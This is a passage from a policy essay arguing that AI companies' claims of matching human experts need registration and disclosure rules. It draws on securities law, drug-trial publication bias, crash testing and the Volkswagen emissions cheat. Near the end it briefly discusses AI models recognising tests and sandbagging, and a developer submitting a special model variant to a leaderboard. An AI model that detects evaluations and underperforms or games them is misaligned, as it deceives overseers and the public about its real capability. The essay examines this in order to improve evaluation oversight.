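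The same claim can also expose a company to liability for securities fraud if investors rely on it. The main US rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements about something important to investors, as well as half-truths that mislead them. It applies to both private and public share sales, but investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

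Suppose a company tells investors that its system beat accountants in a blind test, but doesn't mention that the system lost four other such tests. The statement is true, but the omission could make it misleading. Investors would have a much weaker case if the company had said nothing about accountants, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that pure silence can't support a private lawsuit under SEC Rule 10b-5(b).

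The standard is stricter when a company first offers its shares to the public, as OpenAI may do in 2027. If the registration statement, the document in which a company describes itself to investors, contains an important error or misleading omission, investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. An executive who tells reporters that he personally thinks AGI has arrived takes less legal risk than a company that puts the same sentence in its registration statement.

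The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, has brought a case over a claim that AI had replaced human work. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had told investors that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, but the great majority of orders needed human help.

Securities law will probably make a company's lawyers read its benchmark claims more carefully before a share offering. They will likely use more cautious wording and list more risks. The law may not lead to more tests, because a company that doesn't know how its product compares with people has fewer unfavorable facts to disclose.

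### What happened in medicine

Drug companies have faced all of these duties for much longer. They must test a drug on people before they can sell it, and regulators see the results, but for a long time nobody made the companies publish them.

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in medical journals.

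| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, though the drugs still worked better than a placebo overall.

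The study shows how the EU's approach could fail. The FDA had all 74 trials on file, and the public still had the wrong impression for years. But the files also allowed researchers to discover the problem. If the AI Office keeps every human baseline that developers report, and researchers can eventually see them, they could do the same count for AI.

Registration should make it harder to hide a trial or change its goal afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

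The 49-point drop is too large to be a fluke (95% interval roughly 28 to 69 points), but registration may not have caused all of it. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved a lot over these decades, so new treatments had a harder standard to beat. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations, such as a change in how many trials used a placebo. But they had no group of similar trials that stayed unregistered, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. The result supports registration but doesn't show how much it would change another field.

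Even a clear legal duty to publish needs enforcement. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of them, and had posted results at all for 64%. The government could have fined the sponsors who missed the deadline but hadn't.

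### Crash tests and cheating cars

Outsiders can test products and publish the results even when taking part is voluntary for manufacturers, as Euro NCAP does with car crash tests. Euro NCAP sets the tests and obtains ordinary cars, for example by buying them from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send in a specially strengthened one. The manufacturer also can't stop it from publishing a bad rating. These ratings add to a legal minimum, because carmakers must pass legally required safety tests before they can sell a car.

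The programme also makes its tests harder over time and puts the year on each rating. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested a much-updated version of the same basic design. The years let buyers see that the standard had risen. OpenAI could have avoided some of the trouble with Astra's comparison table by marking which test set-up each score came from.

A company can pass a mandatory test without meeting the test's purpose, as Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars had software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as how the steering wheel moved and how long the engine ran, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when US regulators exposed it in 2015.

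Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first evidence by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission or its code.

The closest AI equivalent so far to the code Volkswagen's engineers wrote to detect tests is Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, although Meta did disclose that it was experimental. A model can also learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, a problem car regulators never had. The EU code counts this kind of sandbagging as deception and requires signatories to try to prevent it.

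### What would work for AI

Registration would transfer to AI most easily. Before testing, a developer would file the tasks (sealed, if they are secret), the kind of people it will recruit, the model's settings and which score it will treat as the main result. It would then have to publish the result by a fixed date. Under such a rule, the public would know whether OpenAI had run GDPval on Astra, for which the score is missing. Legislators could require registration without knowing anything about benchmarks.

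A drug company can't avoid registering a trial by skipping it, because it needs the trial to get its drug approved. An AI developer can sell a general-purpose model without comparing it with anyone, so a duty to publish could lead to fewer comparisons. Linking the duty to advertising would reduce this problem. A company that wanted to claim its system matched lawyers would have to register the test first and publish the result, whatever it was. Without such a claim, it would not have to publish anything.

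The speed of change is harder to deal with. The pills on sale are chemically the same as the ones in the trial, and a car model stays much the same for years. But AI companies change their models every few months. If a comparison with doctors takes six months, the system will be out of date by the time the results appear.

An auditor who had already tested 50 lawyers on secret tasks could reuse their results and grade only each new model's work, ideally mixed with some of the lawyers' old work so that the graders couldn't tell which was which. A law would also need to define when a changed model counts as new. The state laws already apply to "substantially modified" versions but don't specify how much change is substantial.

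The other big difference is that AI capability is harder to measure. Everyone agrees that a heart attack is bad, and nitrogen oxides can be measured in grams, but expert graders on GDPval often disagreed about whose work was better. A law that named a particular AI test would also become outdated. If a legislature had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, developers would have been filing near-perfect scores by November, and nobody could have used them to tell which model was better. It would be safer for the law to specify what a developer must disclose about a test, and let professional bodies and evaluators debate which tests are worth running.
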